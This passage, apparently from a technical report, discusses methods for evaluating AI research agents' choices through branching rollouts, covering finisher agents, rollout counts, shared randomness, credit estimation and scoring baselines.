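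*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) found a similar reversal in chess. Each side in its tag-team games had a strong program and a weak one, and a coin flip decided which one played each move. The weak program imitated players at about the 20th percentile of an online chess site. One of the strong programs chose its moves by considering who might play the next two turns. Counting draws as half a win, it scored 66% against a team whose strong program was Leela, a top chess program, but only 14% against Leela in ordinary chess. Leela's moves are excellent if Leela also plays the moves that follow, but they can leave a weak partner in a position it can't handle.

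In research, a weak agent may not get an idea running at all. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) had Claude 4.5 Sonnet propose ideas for two problems in training language models. When Sonnet also wrote the code, 84% of its ideas for one problem and 90% for the other ran successfully. When GPT-5 wrote the code for the same ideas, 42% and 78% did. GPT-5 had more trouble with its own ideas too, so coding skill explains at least part of the difference.

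Failures like these favour easy options. Si and colleagues also trained a model to propose ideas, giving it a reward of zero whenever the code failed. Versions of two simple changes made up 51 of the 128 ideas in a batch at the start of training and 119 by the end.

### Value under a policy and optimal value

Reinforcement learning distinguishes the value of an action under a given policy from its optimal value. Branch value is the first kind, because it assumes a stated continuation policy μ. Optimal value assumes the best possible continuation:

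Q*(h, a) = max Q_μ(h, a), with the maximum taken over all policies μ

In *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*, written in the 1990s, Tesauro and Galperin (2025) estimated the first kind of value for backgammon moves. A fixed player did the rollouts with different dice rolls, and their program chose the move that won the most points on average.

Bertsekas explains in *Multiagent Rollout Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that choosing actions this way gives a policy at least as good as the one that did the rollouts. The improved policy can then do the next round of rollouts. Li and Bertsekas point out in *Most Likely Sequence Generation for n-Grams, Transformers, HMMs, and Markov Chains* (2024) that enough rounds lead to the optimal policy if the number of states is finite.

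The guarantee applies to an agent that follows branch values measured with its own play. If the weak agent in the table followed the strong agent's values, it would switch to the ambitious option, and its chance of success would fall from 40% to 15%. *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher* (Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2015) proves that this kind of error can be arbitrarily large. In its example, option a scores very slightly higher than option b when a reference policy finishes both branches. But the learner acts differently from the reference at the next step, and b is far better when the learner finishes both branches itself. The paper's solution is to choose either the reference or the learner at random to finish each rollout.

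A weak finisher can still rank options usefully. One of Tesauro and Galperin's backgammon programs, about as good as a human beginner, lost an average of 0.65 points a game to the strong program TD-Gammon. When it chose each move by playing out the options with its own weak play, it lost an average of only 0.02. But even a poor backgammon player can finish every game, whereas a weak research agent may never get an ambitious method to work.

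### What each finisher can tell us

If the tested agent finishes its own branches, the results show whether it chose well for itself. A developer needs this version to find out how much a particular agent would improve if it made better choices. It takes a lot of computing because models can't share rollouts. With three options and five rollouts each, testing ten models takes 150 rollouts per decision point, compared with 15 if they share a finisher. The scores are also hard to compare between models, because an agent that fails whichever option it tries has zero regret everywhere.

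Using one fixed reference agent to finish the branches gives every model the same branch values. These values show which option is best for the reference agent, and Meng and colleagues interpret their results as relative to the frozen policy that finishes both branches. Tesauro and Galperin used a fixed reference to grade backgammon players on about 800 positions. TD-Gammon had rolled out every legal move in each position, and a player's score was the average number of points its choices gave up. The scores agreed well with results from thousands of full games. However, Tesauro and Galperin were suspicious of one very good score because the player was built on the same network that had produced the rollout results. Models closely related to a reference agent could have the same advantage in a research test.

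A model also can't choose well for another agent without information about that agent. The question should specify which agent will do the work, what tools it will have, and how much time it will get. Otherwise, a model may pick the ambitious option only because it assumed a more capable agent would do the work.

Having a stronger agent finish each branch shows which direction is best when carried out well. This suits a test of whether a model can recognise a promising idea that it couldn't implement itself. But a very strong agent may succeed after a bad choice as easily as after a good one.

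Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, examine this problem in models that solve mathematics problems. They score a reasoning step by how much it changes the chance that a separate model, the prover, will reach the right answer:

progress(h, a) = Q_μ(h, a) − V_μ(h)

Here μ is the prover and V_μ(h) is its chance of success before the step. A prover that nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails gives almost every step a score of zero.

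They make stronger provers by allowing a model K attempts and counting a success if any of them is right. If one attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − q)ᴷ. Take two steps after which a single attempt succeeds 10% and 20% of the time:

| Attempts allowed | After the first step | After the second step | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
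| 4 | 34% | 59% | 25 points |
| 32 | 96.6% | 99.9% | 3 points |

When Setlur and colleagues used these scores to guide a small model's search for solutions, four attempts worked better than two or 32. For a model with 27 billion parameters, a weaker prover with 9 billion worked better than using the model as its own prover. The researchers add that the prover must not rank steps too differently from the model it is helping.

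They aim to improve a model, which requires a signal that distinguishes its steps. A test instead measures how much a choice matters for a given agent. If a strong agent succeeds 96.6% of the time after one option and 99.9% after the other, the choice matters little for that agent, and using a different finisher to widen the gap would measure something different. An experimenter can still avoid wasting rollouts by choosing tasks on which the finisher sometimes fails.

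Human finishers show which direction works best for people. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) had researchers carry out randomly assigned ideas, some from people and some from a language model. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that 43 researchers carried out one idea each, spending an average of 94 hours on each of the 24 AI ideas and 113 on each of the 19 human ones, or about 4,400 hours in total for a single rollout of each idea. People also remember the first branch when they start the second, so each rollout needs someone new, and differences in skill add to the noise.

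Finishing each branch with best play, meaning the best possible decision at every step, would show which option could lead to the best result. Nobody can do this for research, and most experimenters can't run even one round of improvement, in which rollouts guide each later decision. If each of 15 rollouts contains ten further decisions, and each decision needs 15 rollouts of its own, that adds 2,250 rollouts. Chess programs come much closer to best play, but *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) finds that their evaluations often have limited practical value for people because they assume a precise sequence of best moves.

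A fixed reference agent is the most practical finisher for comparing many models. The experimenter can repeat some decision points with a second finisher of different strength. If the best option changes with the finisher, that decision point has no single right answer, and the experimenter should report the two results separately.

### TasteVal's fixed coder

TasteVal, which Jaffe and Sherburn released in October 2026, fixes only part of the continuation policy. The tested model plans the experiments, and Claude Opus 4.8 codes them for every model and every human expert, without being told whether the researcher is a model or a human. The coder may not change an experiment or fill in important details. If something essential is missing, it marks the experiment as failed and explains what was unclear, so the researcher can send a complete description.

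Each of the eight tasks has a budget of 40 hours on one H100 GPU. The main measure is the compute multiplier, which is the GPU time the best human expert needs to reach a given score divided by the GPU time the model needs to reach it. The best of the 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.30 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

Separating the two roles doesn't seem to make models perform worse. Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84 when it directed the separate coder and 0.80 when it did everything itself, although the uncertainty is large enough to hide a moderate difference. Since the coder was also Opus 4.8, this comparison doesn't show how a weaker coder would affect the results.

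TasteVal scores whole runs rather than single choices, but a branching test could also separate coding from decision-making. One coder would implement every branch, while either the tested model or a fixed researcher made the later decisions. If the tested model made them, a branch's result would still depend on how well that model interprets results and plans its next experiments, but not on how well it codes.

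### When the agent leaves its branch

An agent might not carry out the option that the experimenter assigned. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) checked 2,053 written project instructions against the code that agents had submitted. Average compliance was 59.8%, and most instructions were either always or never followed. A branch would not test its assigned option if the agent never followed that option.

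*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,120 runs in which four fairly small or older models repaired software. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, fix it and check the fix. Models often skipped parts of the plan or returned to their usual order. One kept reproducing the bug first even when the plan put the fix first. Repeating the standard plan to the models every five steps raised the success rate of all four.

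Agents may also do poorly on a direction that doesn't suit their habits. When Liu and colleagues added a step that ran the project's existing tests at the start, DeepSeek-V3 solved fewer problems. It didn't normally run those tests, and their long output seems to have distracted it from the bug. Two models that already ran them were barely affected. A good direction can therefore get a low branch value because the finisher handled an unfamiliar instruction badly.

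One remedy is to let the agent choose the option itself. The experimenter samples the agent's next move from the saved state until the agent picks the direction the branch needs, then lets it continue with its own reasoning in place. An option the agent picks 5% of the time takes 20 samples on average, which uses far less computing than a rollout. This doesn't work for options the agent never picks.

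If agents drop one option for the other, the measured gap shrinks. Suppose the strong agent in the first table abandons the ambitious option in 60% of rollouts and does the modest one instead. If switching costs no time and has nothing to do with how the work is going, the measured value of the ambitious option is

0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 45% = 55%

The gap falls from 25 points to 10. Discarding the rollouts that switched would not fix this in practice, because agents are more likely to abandon work that is going badly. If seven of ten rollouts were going to succeed and the agent abandoned the other three, the success rate among the remaining seven would be 100%. It is safer to average every rollout under the option it was assigned and report separately how many kept to that option.

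### Holding the agent to its option

Two branches can also converge for good reasons. For example, an agent might see the scale sweep fail and move on to fine-tuning the embedding table. Forcing it to keep adjusting the scale for the rest of the run would make a quick, informative experiment look like a serious mistake.

Letting the agent switch to another option later measures the value of trying the assigned option next, while holding the agent to that option until the end measures the value of committing to it. The second approach suits choices that are hard to reverse, such as spending the whole remaining budget on one training run.

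A compromise is to hold the agent to its assigned option for a set time and then let it switch. This keeps the agent from dropping the option too early, but some options need more time than others. In the bird-sound example, two hours might be plenty for mixing in background noise but too short for training a model with twice as many layers. The experimenter could instead hold the agent in each branch until the option produces its first validation result, up to a time limit.

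Free switching also depends on how readily the finisher gives up. In TasteVal, human experts cancelled an average of 5.4 of the 49 experiments they proposed per run, while Claude Fable 5.1 cancelled 0.6 of 24, usually because of a bug. An option that fails slowly will look worse if the finisher persists for too long than if it stops early.

### Cutting branches short

Stopping every branch early saves computing time. Stopping nine-hour branches after three hours, for example, cuts it by two-thirds. But the experimenter then needs a way to judge unfinished work.

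Tesauro and Galperin used truncated rollouts for backgammon, in which the program played only seven or 11 steps and then used a neural network's estimate of the position reached. This was at least ten times faster than playing to the end because the games were shorter and the estimates varied less than final results. One small network lost 0.0152 points per move when playing normally and 0.0032 with 11-step rollouts. The network's estimates are biased, so the choices were probably somewhat worse than full rollouts with the same network would have given, but full rollouts would have been too slow to use during play.

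Research has no comparable evaluator for a half-finished project. The obvious substitute, the best score so far, favours options that raise the score early. Suppose one option scores 60 after three hours and finishes at 62, while another scores 50 after three hours and finishes at 75. If the branches stop at three hours, the first option looks better even though the second would finish higher.

In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn recalculated their results as if every run had stopped early. The ranking of models after five of the 40 GPU-hours correlated at 0.94 with the final ranking, and the correlation was at least 0.97 from ten hours onwards. But each model's rank is based on an average of many runs across the tasks, so early and late gains can balance out. A comparison of two branches at one decision point averages over far fewer runs. Newer models also often make late progress. Fable 5.1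 improved its selected solution after 30 hours in 43% of its runs, compared with 21% for GPT-5.

Those runs were also planned for 40 hours. An agent that knows it has only three hours may choose quicker experiments, so giving it a smaller budget is different from stopping it early without warning. To estimate what the full run would have achieved, the experimenter should keep the original budget in the agent's instructions. The experimenter can let a random sample of branches run to the end and check whether the option that leads after three hours usually still leads after nine.

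## Estimating a branch's value from a few runs

Rollouts from the same saved state end with different scores, so the experimenter has to decide how many to run on each branch. That number largely determines how much compute the test takes.

### From one rollout to 95

Suppose each rollout either succeeds or fails, the true success rate is 60% on one branch and 40% on the other, and the remaining work takes 20 hours on one H100.

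Suppose the better branch succeeds 60% of the time and the worse one 40%. With one rollout per branch, the better branch succeeds while the worse one fails in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of comparisons. The opposite happens in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, and the other 48% are ties. The worse branch therefore wins 16 out of every 52 comparisons that aren't ties, or about 31%.

The standard error measures how far the observed gap typically falls from the true one. With K rollouts per branch it is

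√(0.6 × 0.4 / K + 0.4 × 0.6 / K)

With eight rollouts each, this is about 0.24, which is larger than the true gap of 0.20.

| Rollouts per branch | Standard error | Better branch ahead | Tied | Worse branch ahead | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 36.0% | 48.0% | 16.0% | 40 |
| 8 | 0.24 | 71.6% | 14.2% | 14.2% | 320 |
| 40 | 0.11 | 95.6% | 1.7% | 2.7% | 1,600 |
| 95 | 0.07 | 99.7% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 3,800 |

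A formal test sets a higher bar than having the right branch ahead. Researchers usually ask for a 5% significance level, meaning that the test wrongly reports a difference 5% of the time when there is none. They also ask for 80% power, meaning that the test detects a real gap of the stated size 80% of the time. For success rates p and r, the number of rollouts per branch is about

K = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + r(1 − r)] / (p − r)²

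where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. With 60% and 40%, K is about 95, so one decision point takes 190 rollouts and 3,800 H100-hours.

If an experimenter only wants the better branch to score higher, 40 rollouts per branch could be enough. But nobody knows the gap in success rates beforehand, and halving it roughly quadruples the number of rollouts the formal test needs. With success rates of 55% and 45%, the test would need about 390 per branch.

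### How many rollouts other studies needed

Studies that train models on mathematics problems have tried far fewer runs. *ForkGRPO* (2026) estimated the chance of success from intermediate states in school mathematics problems, then checked how often small samples agreed with 32 rollouts about whether one state was better than the next. Agreement was 74.4% with two rollouts per state, 84.1% with four, 92.3% with eight and 94.8% with 16.

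These figures make small samples look somewhat more accurate than they are, because the samples came from the same 32 rollouts. The average error also fell from 0.22 with four rollouts to 0.07 with eight. Doubling a sample normally cuts the error by only about a third, so the result needs repeating before anyone adopts eight rollouts as a rule.

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) used rollouts from the middle of a solution to decide which steps a model should learn from. A small model became more accurate when trained with three rollouts per state than with one, and more accurate still with nine. Training with nine also took less time overall, because the less noisy signal more than made up for the slower updates.

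They also compared their estimates for a larger model with averages over 256 rollouts. Between 70% and 90% of the estimates were within 0.05 of those averages. With nine rollouts, the possible estimates are multiples of one ninth, so the estimate for a state with a true value of 0.5 can never be within 0.05 of it. Most of the states must therefore have led almost certainly to success or to failure. An experimenter picks decision points in research because their outcome is uncertain, so these points will usually need more rollouts.

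Results from agents on longer tasks support this. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that detecting a 2-point difference between two agents takes about nine runs of each, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. Each run covers a whole benchmark, which already averages out much of the luck. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) makes a similar calculation for methods that automatically improve an agent. The median gain reported in nine papers on such methods was 3.4 points. Confirming a gain of that size would take five independent runs per method on a spreadsheet benchmark and 23 on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks.

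### Sharing the luck between branches

Using the same random numbers for both branches can reduce the number of rollouts needed. Suppose a random number between 0 and 1 decides each rollout. The better branch succeeds when the number is below 0.6, and the worse one when it is below 0.4. If both branches use the same number, the better branch wins 20% of the time, the worse one never wins, and the rest are ties. The average gap is still 20 points, but the variance of the gap falls from 0.48 to 0.16, which reduces the required number of rollout pairs from 95 to about 32.

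Language models use random numbers to choose each token, so two runs can use the same ones. A common method adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. Two runs that share these numbers will usually pick the same token wherever their probabilities are similar. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, shared random numbers in this way to compare different models on the same questions. This cut the number of samples needed by 40% for one pair of models and by up to 75% for very similar models, but made essentially no difference for very different ones.

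Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *Same Luck, Different Choice*, applied the idea to branches. Their agents answer questions by searching a fixed collection of documents, so the only luck is in the model's own sampling. If ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the correlation between the two branches' outcomes, then

variance with shared luck = (1 − ρ) × variance with separate luck

They measured an average ρ of 0.57, which would reduce the 95 pairs in the example to 41. They also checked 1,036 decisions against reference values from 128 rollouts each. Among decisions that mattered, a single comparison favoured the wrong action 21.7% of the time with separate luck and 6.9% with shared luck.

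If both branches start from the same random seed, one extra word in one of them misaligns every later random number. Surio and colleagues avoid this by tying each random number to a turn, a line and a position within the line. With only a shared seed, ρ was just 0.29.

Long research branches are a hard case. The correlation fell from 0.72 for decisions with almost no effect to 0.21 for those with the largest effects, because a choice that matters changes what the agent does next. It also fell when the search tool behaved randomly. Surio and colleagues tested runs with at most eight searches and say that long research runs remain untested. Experimenters using a company's hosted model may also be unable to control its random numbers.

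Some of the luck in research is easier to share between branches, such as a model's starting weights and the order of its training data. The first rollout on each branch would use one seed, the second would use another, and so on. The experimenter should then compare average scores rather than count wins, because sharing luck can change the number of wins even when the branches stay the same. In the example, it reduces the better branch's wins from 36% to 20%.

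### Graded scores and long tails

Recording only success or failure throws information away. Suppose that scores on both branches follow bell curves with the same spread, and that success means passing a mark halfway between the two averages. Success rates of 60% and 40% then mean that the averages are about 0.507 standard deviations apart. Comparing the scores themselves takes

K = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.507² ≈ 61

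rollouts per branch, about a third fewer than 95.

The three repeated programming runs by Lim and colleagues had a standard deviation of 10.4 points. If their restarted runs varied that much, then by the same formula, confirming the 10.8-point gain from switching strategy would take about 15 rollouts of each strategy rather than one. A standard deviation from three runs is very rough, so the number needed could be several times higher or lower.

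Research scores often don't follow a bell curve. *The Resolution Hypothesis* found that many of its score distributions had several peaks, because independent runs produced agents of different quality. Crashes can also create a separate peak. If successful rollouts score about 70 with a standard deviation of 5, and one rollout in ten crashes and scores zero, the overall standard deviation rises to about 21.5. The experimenter then needs nearly 19 times as many rollouts to detect the same gap. The crash rate and the scores of completed runs are easier to interpret when reported separately, although branch value has to include both.

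Rare breakthroughs are harder to deal with. Suppose one option always improves a model by 3 points, while another improves it by 1 point in 95% of rollouts and by 60 points in the other 5%. The second option is better on average, at 3.95 points. But there is a 66% chance (0.95⁸) that eight rollouts will contain no breakthrough, and then the second option will look worse. Its eight scores will be almost identical, so the standard error will be close to zero and the experimenter will be confident in the wrong answer.

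Using the median would give stable results, but it would always favour the first option. That might suit a team that needs a dependable gain, but not one looking for a breakthrough. The experimenter should decide which of these goals the test is about before seeing any scores.

When scores have a fixed minimum and maximum, Meng and colleagues use a guarantee that holds whatever the shape of the distribution. For scores between 0 and 1, the average of M paired differences is within

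√(2 ln(2/0.05) / M)

of the true gap at least 95% of the time. Getting this down to 0.2 takes 185 pairs.

### Dropping clear losers

Giving every option the same number of rollouts is wasteful if some options are plainly bad. Statisticians study this problem as best-arm identification, named after the arms of slot machines that pay out at different unknown rates. *Asymptotically Optimal Linear Best Feasible Arm Identification with Fixed Budget* (2025) distinguishes between finding the most reliable answer within a fixed number of trials and reaching a given level of confidence in the fewest trials.

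Sequential halving is a simple method for a fixed budget. It divides the budget equally between rounds. Each round tries all the remaining options equally often and then drops the worse half. With four options and 80 rollouts, there are two rounds of 40. Each option gets ten rollouts in the first round, and the better two get 20 more each in the second, for a total of 30. Splitting the budget equally among all four options would give each one 20.

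The method can't help with only two options, since there is nothing to drop before the final comparison. An experimenter could instead test for a difference at intervals and stop when one appears. But testing at the 5% level five times at even intervals raises the chance of a false alarm to about 14%, so the early tests need a stricter threshold.

Close competitors also limit the savings. *Revisiting Simple Regret* (2022) gives the standard measure of difficulty, the sum of 1/gap² over all the options except the best. For options that succeed 60%, 58% and 20% of the time, it is

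1/0.02² + 1/0.40² = 2,500 + 6.25

Nearly all the rollouts go into separating the first two options, although they differ by only 2 points. Finding an option that is good enough, such as one within 5 points of the best, takes far fewer.

Sequential halving is also slower, because each round has to wait for the previous one to finish. Eighty rollouts that could run side by side in 20 hours take 40 hours in two rounds. *A Batch Sequential Halving Algorithm without Performance Degradation* (2024) adapts the method to trials run in batches. *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2015) applies halving to partly trained models, dropping the half with the worse results so far. In a research test, this approach would have the same drawback as cutting branches short.

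A more serious problem is that these methods are designed to find the best option, but the experimenter also needs to know how much worse the tested model's pick was. If that pick is dropped in the first round, its value is estimated from only ten rollouts. Those rollouts are also likely to have been unlucky, since bad luck is one reason an option gets dropped. *On conditional versus marginal bias in multi-armed bandits* (2020) proves that after sequential halving, the average score of a dropped option is biased low. Regret calculated from that score would be too high. The experimenter can avoid this by running a fixed number of fresh rollouts on both the best option and the model's pick, and using only those to measure the gap.

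### Judging a model over many decision points

A test can measure a model's judgment without determining which option is better at every decision point. Suppose there are many points, each with one option that succeeds 60% of the time and another that succeeds 40% of the time. The experimenter runs each option once per point and subtracts the rejected option's score from the chosen option's score. The average difference will be near zero for a model that guesses and near 0.20 for one that always picks the better option.

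Telling those two models apart takes about 95 decision points with one pair of rollouts each. The average across those points is reliable even though the individual results are not. This takes 190 rollouts in total, the same number needed to get a reliable result at a single point.

Most models will fall between the two. A model that picks the better option 75% of the time has an average difference of 0.10, and telling it apart from a guesser takes about 400 points and 16,000 H100-hours. Comparing two good models takes more points. If one is right at 80% of points and the other at 70%, and they disagree at 30%, their averages differ by 0.04 and the experimenter would need about 3,000 points. Only the 900 or so points where the models disagree need rollouts, but a third model would disagree with them at other points, which would then need rollouts too.

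For a fixed number of rollouts, it is usually better to add decision points than to repeat the same ones. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) shows that when M tasks are each run n times, random variation between runs of the same task adds a term proportional to 1/(M × n) to the variance of the average, so increasing either number reduces it. But only adding tasks reduces the error from having chosen an unusually easy or hard set. At some points it is still useful to run each option at least twice, because a single rollout doesn't show how much the results vary.

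Pooling works less well when the points are not independent. Ten points from one run share the same files, bugs and early decisions, so they provide less information than ten points from ten runs. A few points with very large gaps can also dominate the average. A developer can't use the pooled average to determine whether the agent was right at a particular step.

### Predicting every decision and rerunning a few

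Meng and colleagues combine many rough estimates in a training method called PCCC-RL, short for prefix-conditioned counterfactual credit. Their agent can search for passages, read one, verify a claim or give a final answer. It scores 1 only if both the answer and the full set of supporting evidence are correct. The credit for an action is its value minus the average value of the alternatives:

Δ(h, a) = Q(h, a) − B(h)

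B(h) is the average value of an alternative that a separate process proposes after seeing only the prefix. Rerunning every decision would take too much computing.

1. A small predictor, trained on earlier batches, estimates the credit d of every action.

2. The system decides at random whether to rerun each decision. The probability q is higher when the prediction is likely to be wrong, when the credit would strongly affect the training update, and when the rerun is cheap. It is never below 5%.

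3. For each selected decision, the system restores the saved state twice. It carries out the original action in one copy and an alternative in the other, and the same frozen agent finishes both. D is the first score minus the second.

4. The system corrects the prediction:

estimated credit = d + (S/q) × (D − d)

S is 1 if the system reran the decision and 0 if it didn't. The system keeps the prediction unchanged unless it reran the decision, in which case it adds the prediction's observed error divided by the probability of a rerun. If it reruns a quarter of decisions, each error it finds counts four times, because each decision it reruns also represents three that it doesn't.

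The example of 60% and 40% shows how this works. The true credit is 0.2. Suppose the predictor gives 0.1 and q is 0.25. Three-quarters of the time there is no rerun, and the estimate is 0.1. When there is a rerun, the estimate is 3.7 if the original action wins, −0.3 if the two tie and −4.3 if the alternative wins. On average,

0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × (0.36 × 3.7 − 0.48 × 0.3 − 0.16 × 4.3) = 0.2

This is the correct credit, even though the prediction was wrong by half and no individual estimate was close. The average stays correct however poor the predictor is, as long as the system finalizes its predictions before receiving the new results and divides by the probabilities it actually used.

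The variance of the estimate has two terms:

variance = σ²/q + (1/q − 1) × (d − Δ)²

The first term comes from luck in the rollouts. σ² is the variance of D, and dividing it by q makes the term larger when reruns are rare. The second term comes from the predictor's error, d − Δ, and disappears if the prediction is perfect or the system reruns everything. In the example, the first term is 0.48/0.25 = 1.92 and the second is 3 × 0.01 = 0.03, so even a perfect predictor would barely reduce the noise. Prediction helps most when outcomes depend little on luck and the credits of different decisions vary widely.

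### Why the alternatives come from the prefix alone

The process that proposes alternatives has no access to the action the agent took. If it did, it could propose weak alternatives that make a bad action look good.

There is also a mathematical reason. Training makes an action more or less likely in proportion to its credit. Subtracting the same number from the credit of every action at a decision point has no effect on average, because the actions' probabilities must still add up to 1, but subtracting a different number for each action can change what the agent learns. Meng and colleagues give a minimal example with two actions, one always scoring 1 and the other always scoring 0. If the number subtracted is the score of the action taken, every credit is zero and the agent learns nothing.

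*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* breaks this rule, because its system samples until it gets an action different from the original. The consequences are milder than in the example. If the alternatives otherwise follow the agent's own probabilities, the average credit is

(Q(h, a) − V(h)) / (1 − π(a | h))

where V(h) is the average value over everything the agent might do and π(a | h) is the probability of the action it took. The sign is right, but an action that the agent takes 80% of the time gets five times the usual credit. When Meng and colleagues let the reference depend on the action in their own method, accuracy on one set of questions fell by 1.5 points.

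The same precaution applies to writing the options in a test of research choices.

### What PCCC-RL achieved

To check the estimates, Meng and colleagues built an artificial environment with 2,000 decision points. Only three more decisions followed each point, with three options each, so the researchers could calculate every credit exactly. The predictor alone had a typical error of 0.116. Correcting its estimates with targeted reruns lowered the error to 0.067, while choosing the reruns uniformly at random lowered it slightly more, to 0.065. The targeted method was designed to reduce errors in the training update instead, and it beat uniform sampling by 7% on that measure.

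The 0.067 error is what remains after averaging 256 repetitions of the whole procedure at each decision point. Averaging that many reduces random error 16-fold, so a single repetition would have a typical error of about 1.1, on a scale where true credits lie between −1 and 1. For any one decision, the uncorrected prediction is much closer to the truth. But the correction's errors cancel out over many decisions, whereas a predictor can be wrong in the same direction every time. For example, the predictor that Kazemnejad and colleagues trained did well on a standard measure of fit, but for most of training it was little better than chance at picking the best of five next steps.

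Meng and colleagues then trained a model with 7 billion parameters to answer questions that require several linked facts. The table shows how often it got both the answer and the evidence right, averaged over eight training runs.

| Training method | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| Final score only, no reruns | 51.83% | 31.03% |
| Reruns used to train a predictor, with no correction | 52.52% | 32.96% |
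| PCCC-RL | 56.71% | 36.82% |

The second method had the same access to reruns, so the gains of 4.19 and 3.86 points over it come from how PCCC-RL uses them. On MuSiQue, using the predictor alone lowered the score by 2.29 points, and choosing reruns uniformly lowered it by 0.97. Giving the two branches separate randomness lowered it by only 0.16, which is further evidence that shared randomness helps less in some settings than in others.

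The benefit appeared only after many updates. After a single update from identical data, PCCC-RL scored 0.12 points higher than a method without the correction on one set of questions and 0.36 points higher on the other, and both differences could be due to chance. Some individual corrections were very large, and the 1% of decisions with the most weight accounted for about 26% of the total weight in the updates. With the largest computing budget tested, uniform reruns scored 39.5% on MuSiQue and targeted reruns scored 36.8%, but results varied too much between runs to be sure which is better.

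None of these methods can correct a score that is consistently wrong. When Meng and colleagues corrupted 20% of the labels used in training, accuracy on MuSiQue fell from 36.8% to 30.2%. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* similarly warns that if restoring a saved state always damages one branch more than the other, extra rollouts make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

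## Turning branch values into a score for the choice

Different scoring methods can rank the same two models in opposite orders. Suppose a test has three decision points with two options each. The options differ in value by 0.30 at one point and by 0.02 at each of the other two. Model A picks the better option only at the two points where the gap is 0.02, and model B picks it only at the point where the gap is 0.30.

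| | Model A | Model B | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of points where it picked the best option | 67% | 33% | 50% |
| Mean regret | 0.100 | 0.013 | 0.057 |
| Total regret as a share of the total gap | 88% | 12% | 50% |

Model A is right twice as often as model B, but it gives up 7.5 times as much value, which is more than a coin flip would give up.

### Accuracy, regret and share of the gap

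Accuracy, the share of points where the model picked the best option, counts every mistake equally. Mean regret weights mistakes by size, so it better measures how much an agent's choices hurt its results. But regret has the same units as the task's score, so averaging it across tasks makes no sense when one is scored in percentage points and another in validation loss.

Dividing regret by the gap removes the units, but the result depends on whether the division comes before or after combining the decision points. With two options, regret at a single point is either zero or the whole gap, so dividing at each point and then averaging gives the error rate, 33% for model A and 67% for model B. Adding up the regrets and the gaps before dividing, as in the table, gives the large decision more weight than the small ones. An experimenter with several tasks can do this within each task and then average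 across tasks.

With more than two options, the natural gap is the distance from the best option to the worst, and a bad option can distort it. If three options are worth 70, 68 and 40, picking the second gives up 2 of 30 points, or 7% of the gap. Without the option worth 40, the gap is only 2 points, so the same pick gives up 100% of it.

### Credit for stated probabilities

None of these scores distinguishes a confident pick from a near guess. To do that, the experimenter can ask the model for the probability q that the first option is better, and calculate the Brier score:

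Brier score = (q − y)²

Here y is 1 if the first option is better and 0 if it isn't, and lower scores are better. Answering 50% every time gives 0.25. If a model's estimate of the probability is 70%, its expected score for answering q is 0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q², which is lowest when q is 70%. Without the square, the expected score would be 0.7 − 0.4q, and the best answer would be 100%.

The experimenter rarely knows y for sure, because the branch values are estimates. One solution is to ask how likely a new rollout of the first option is to score higher than a new rollout of the second. A single pair of rollouts then shows which outcome occurred. For options that succeed 60% and 40% of the time, the correct answer is 36%, because 48% of pairs tie.

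The model could also predict each option's value, but accurate predictions don't guarantee good choices. *Theoretical Challenges in Learning for Branch-and-Cut* (2026) studies programs that solve optimisation problems by splitting them into smaller ones. A program whose scores are all close to an expert's can still need a much larger search when it acts on them.

### Baselines

A score means little without something to compare it with. Three baselines need no new branches if the list already includes the options they pick:

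- Random choice earns the average value of the listed options.
- Always continuing means picking whichever option extends the current direction. The experimenter should decide which option that is before seeing any branch values.
- The original agent's own choice shows whether the tested model would have improved the run. This baseline is too easy to beat if the decision points come from failed runs.

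The second baseline can be strong. *A Score Is Not a Policy* (Chadha, 2026) studied a small puzzle-solving network, which is much simpler than a research agent. One part, the manager, sets an internal direction for another part over eight passes. After each of passes 2 to 7, the manager can keep the direction or replace it. Chadha copied the network's state at 384 of these points, tried both options and compared them two steps later. Keeping the direction won 90.4% of the time, so a rule that never changes direction would be about 90% accurate.

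Chadha then trained a small predictor to tell which option would win. It was right on 109 of 114 new decisions (95.6%). But replacing the direction won only 12 times, always after pass 2. The reported figures imply 19 decisions at each pass, so a rule that replaces the direction after pass 2 and otherwise keeps it would get 107 right without using any information about the puzzle. Chadha decided that this was too little evidence to train a controller on the predictor's score, so the effect of such training on the final results is unknown.

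A different learned score did control the network. In three training runs, the manager learned when to replace its direction, and it did worse than the best fixed schedule tested on the same network each time, by 2.05, 0.34 and 0.06 percentage points. In the first run, it replaced the direction after pass 2 on 99% of puzzles, although waiting until after pass 4 gave better final answers. The two-step comparison had also favoured replacement only after pass 2, which shows that a short branch can mislead. The 0.06-point difference may not be real, because Chadha picked the best schedule using the same puzzles used to score it.

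Baselines also show how much there is to gain. On the first network, choosing one of six schedules at random gave 51.79% accuracy, the best fixed schedule gave 52.12%, and choosing the best schedule for each puzzle in hindsight gave 52.26%. The fixed schedule therefore captured 71% of the possible improvement over random choice. The general formula is

skill = (value of the model's picks − value of the baseline) / (value of the best options − value of the baseline)

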